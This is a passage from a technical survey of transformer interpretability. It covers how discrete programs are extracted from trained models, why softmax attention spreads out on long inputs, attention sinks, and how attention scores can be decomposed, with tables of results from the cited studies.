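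Readable code can still be complicated. A sorting program was about 300 lines long and relied partly on rough rules, such as looking for a 1 when filling early positions and a 4 when filling later ones. For many tasks, Friedman and colleagues could write a perfect program by hand within the same restrictions, so they think training is the main difficulty.

Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, found that the usual scores make some programs look much better than they are. Earlier studies counted each output token separately. The table compares that measure with the share of answers that are completely correct, using the best of the models they trained for each task:

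| | Tokens correct (%) | Complete answers correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Counting tokens with the same frequency | 98.41 | 97.45 |
| Addition with hints | 91.52 | 39.66 |
| Ranking by frequency | 82.89 | 16.45 |
| Addition | 75.12 | 2.73 |

Better training data raised the share of complete answers for addition to 76.30%, so the restriction to hard choices was not the only cause of the low scores.

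The discretisation gap can also be large before training ends. Partway through training on addition, a soft model got 90.50% of complete answers right, but the program that Lee and colleagues extracted from it at that point got only 14.16% right.

### Programs extracted from ordinary transformers

Transformer Programs have a special design, so they don't show whether ordinary training leads to discrete rules. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, using small GPT-2-style models, each trained in the standard way on one task. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer.

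The method first rewrites the whole model as a program. The translation is exact if a linear function can replace layer normalization, a step that rescales the vectors inside the model. The method then removes whatever has little effect on the predictions and, where possible, replaces learned matrices with simple rules such as "the key equals the query". Huang and colleagues count an extraction as successful if the program matches the model's predictions on at least 90% of inputs.

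They trained the models on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and then tested them on lengths up to 150. Extraction succeeded only for models that still worked on the longer inputs:

| | Tasks with a model that handles longer inputs | Successful extractions | Other tasks | Successful extractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Huang and colleagues extracted programs from 17 of the 22 models that handle longer inputs. When they required a match only on the training lengths, they could also extract programs from some of the other models.

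Pruning can make the programs very short. It reduced the translation of a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string from 16,201,616 lines to three. The method also automatically recovered an induction head from a model that copies strings without repeated tokens.

However, simple programs don't always need a hard choice. To recognize balanced brackets up to four levels deep, one extracted program gives every position the same weight. After "(()", ignoring the start marker, opening brackets get two thirds of the weight and closing brackets get one third. The next step uses these shares to determine which symbols may follow. Rounding the weights to a single position would lose the shares. Equal weights are therefore the correct result of training here, although they would look like an unfinished choice under the relaxation reading.

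The sorting program combines soft attention with a hard choice. Its attention gives more weight to numbers slightly above the current one, and the next step turns the resulting mixture into a single number. If no larger number remains, the weights spread out, and the same step turns the resulting mixture into the signal to end the list.

Huang and colleagues doubt that a simple program could represent a whole language model, because such models learn from extremely varied text. They suggest that language models may contain small programs for particular tasks, citing induction heads as a reason.

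### Why long inputs weaken a choice

A head can approximate a hard choice well on a short text and badly on a long one. If one item scores 5 above n others that all have the same score, its softmax weight is

e⁵ / (e⁵ + n), or about 148 / (148 + n).

For n = 10, the weight is 0.94. For n = 1,000, it is only 0.13, although the item still has 148 times the weight of any other. Hardmax would give it a weight of 1 in both cases. To keep a weight of 0.94 among 1,000 others, the item would need a lead of 9.6, because each tenfold increase in n adds about 2.3 to the required lead.

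In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove that no attention weight among n items can exceed e^δ/n if the highest and lowest scores differ by at most δ and the temperature is 1. They also prove that the scores stay within fixed limits if there are finitely many possible input vectors and all layers are continuous. Under these conditions, every head that attends to the whole input must spread its weight as the input grows.

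The theorem doesn't give the input length at which this matters. On a computer file of about 4,000 tokens, Veličković and colleagues measured an average score difference of 5.69 across the heads of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. A head with that difference could put at most about 7% of its weight on any one of 4,000 tokens. But the largest difference they measured, 14.78, would allow more than 99%.

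They also trained a model with a single head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16 and tested it on larger sets. A second version lowers the temperature when the weights are spread out. The figures are averages over ten training runs:

| Items in the set | Accuracy, ordinary softmax (%) | Accuracy, adjusted temperature (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| 128 | 89.7 | 89.9 |
| 1,024 | 53.8 | 57.7 |
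| 16,384 | 12.4 | 14.0 |

The adjustment helps only a little. Replacing softmax with hardmax after training isn't safe either, because the wrong item may have the highest score in a larger set. Veličković and colleagues point out that the heads in interpretability studies look sharp on inputs like those in training. A rule that describes a head on those inputs may therefore fail on longer ones.

*Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, by Yang and colleagues (not the group behind Neural LP), shows how to avoid this limit. It starts from a result Hahn proved in 2020. If a soft-attention transformer has fixed parameters, bounded position vectors and layers that can't amplify small differences arbitrarily, then changing one of n input symbols changes any output by at most a constant divided by n. With hard attention, changing one symbol can have a large effect at any input length, and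 soft attention can match this only if the model breaks one of Hahn's conditions.

Yang and colleagues prove that either of two changes is enough for many tasks, including the one that induction heads perform. The temperature can fall as the input grows, or the position vectors can contain numbers that grow with its length. To select the most recent match among n tokens, one of their constructions in effect gives position j the score

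6n × (1 if the token matches, otherwise 0) + 3j.

A match adds 6n, while position adds at most 3n, so any match scores higher than any non-matching token. Each match also scores at least 3 higher than every earlier match. The most recent match therefore gets a weight of about 0.95 or more at any length. If the head looks up a yes-or-no value, the next layer can round the result to exactly 0 or 1, so errors don't build up.

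For general hard-attention transformers, whose values aren't always binary, the temperature must be somewhat lower than the smallest gap between the highest score and the next highest. The error can also grow quickly with the number of layers. These proofs show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training finds them. A transformer with an ordinary softmax and bounded position vectors meets neither of the two conditions.

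### Attention sinks

Many heads in language models put much of their weight on the first token, whatever it is. Xiao and colleagues named this an attention sink in 2023. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that they attribute it to softmax, whose weights must sum to 1 even if no token is a good match. Every later position can attend to the first token, so the surplus weight can always go there.

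Suppose ten tokens are all irrelevant and score −5 each. Softmax gives each a weight of 0.1, exactly as if they all scored +5. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a solution that Miller proposed in 2023, which adds a constant to the denominator:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (1 + Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)).

With a constant of 1, each weight falls to about 0.006 and the head outputs almost nothing. Under ordinary softmax, a first token with a score of 0 and a value vector near zero would have the same effect. It would receive a weight of 0.94 but contribute almost nothing to the output.

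This rule is explicit in Friedman and colleagues' programs, whose heads attend to the first token when nothing matches. A sink in an ordinary head may likewise mean "no match", but researchers disagree. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites one study that interprets the sink as an empty position to attend to when nothing matches, and another that interprets it as a place where the model stores information for later use.

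*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the attention sink in GPT-2-style models to a constant added to every query, the first layer's processing of the position vectors, and the structure of the matrix that produces the keys. Disrupting any of the three weakened, removed or moved the sink. Other models lack one or another of these parts and still have sinks, so the cause must differ between designs. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) claims to prove that softmax makes sinks unavoidable on one class of tasks.

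Sinks aren't always at the beginning of the sequence. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) finds them on language tags and punctuation in the translation model NLLB-200, and recommends filtering them out before analyzing the weights. If a sink has a weight of 0.8 and a content word has 0.12, removing the sink and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 raises the word's weight to 0.6. This makes it easier to see which content words get the most weight, but hides that the head put most of its weight on the sink.

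A token with little meaning can still be essential to the model. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* notes that removing the start marker can substantially harm models that learned to rely on it, although some heads that mainly attend to it may be expendable. In diffusion language models, which revise a text over several rounds, attention sinks move between rounds, and masking the sinks does little harm.

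Gated attention, which Qiu and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes sinks by multiplying a head's output by a number that depends on the input, so the head can output nothing without needing a sink. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports better results from its own method than from gated attention, but it added the gates to existing models during fine-tuning, while Qiu and colleagues mainly build them in from the start of training. A reader interpreting the attention weights of a gated model also has to check the gate, because a weight of 0.9 has almost no effect if the gate is 0.01.

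### Why a head attends where it does

The sink in GPT-2 shows that a weight can be large for reasons that have nothing to do with the meaning of the token. To find the reason, a researcher has to take the score apart. In the first layer of a GPT-2-style model, each vector is the sum of a token part and a position part, so Huang and colleagues can split the score into four terms:

score = token–token + token–position + position–token + position–position.

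The first word in each pair refers to the query and the second to the key. Suppose that, with "cat" as the query, a head gives a high score to the word just before it. If the position–position term accounts for the score, the head attends to the previous position whatever the words are. If the token–token term accounts for it, the head would also connect the two words when they are further apart. A heatmap of a single sentence containing the pair would look the same in both cases.

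In later layers, the vectors also contain the outputs of earlier heads, so the number of terms grows very quickly. An induction head's weights show that it attends to "Lovelace", but it does so because of information that an earlier head placed there. Huang and colleagues therefore remove terms and measure whether the model's predictions change. They also contrast their programs with circuits, maps of the connections that matter for a particular behaviour. A circuit usually applies to one sentence pattern and length, while a program's rule uses variables, much as Neural LP's rules do.

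Even a complete explanation of the attention step may not explain the answer. Lee and colleagues examined a Transformer Program that ranks numbers by frequency. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the correct answer is 4, 3, 1, but the program returned 4, 4, 1. One head had correctly counted four 4s. Its count then changed the scores for the second place in the answer:

| | Score for 3 | Score for 4 |
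|---|---|---|
| All other contributions | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| Contribution from the count of 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

Without the count, the program would have correctly chosen 3. The head's rule is discrete, readable and correct, and the mistake comes from the weights that the final step gives to its result.
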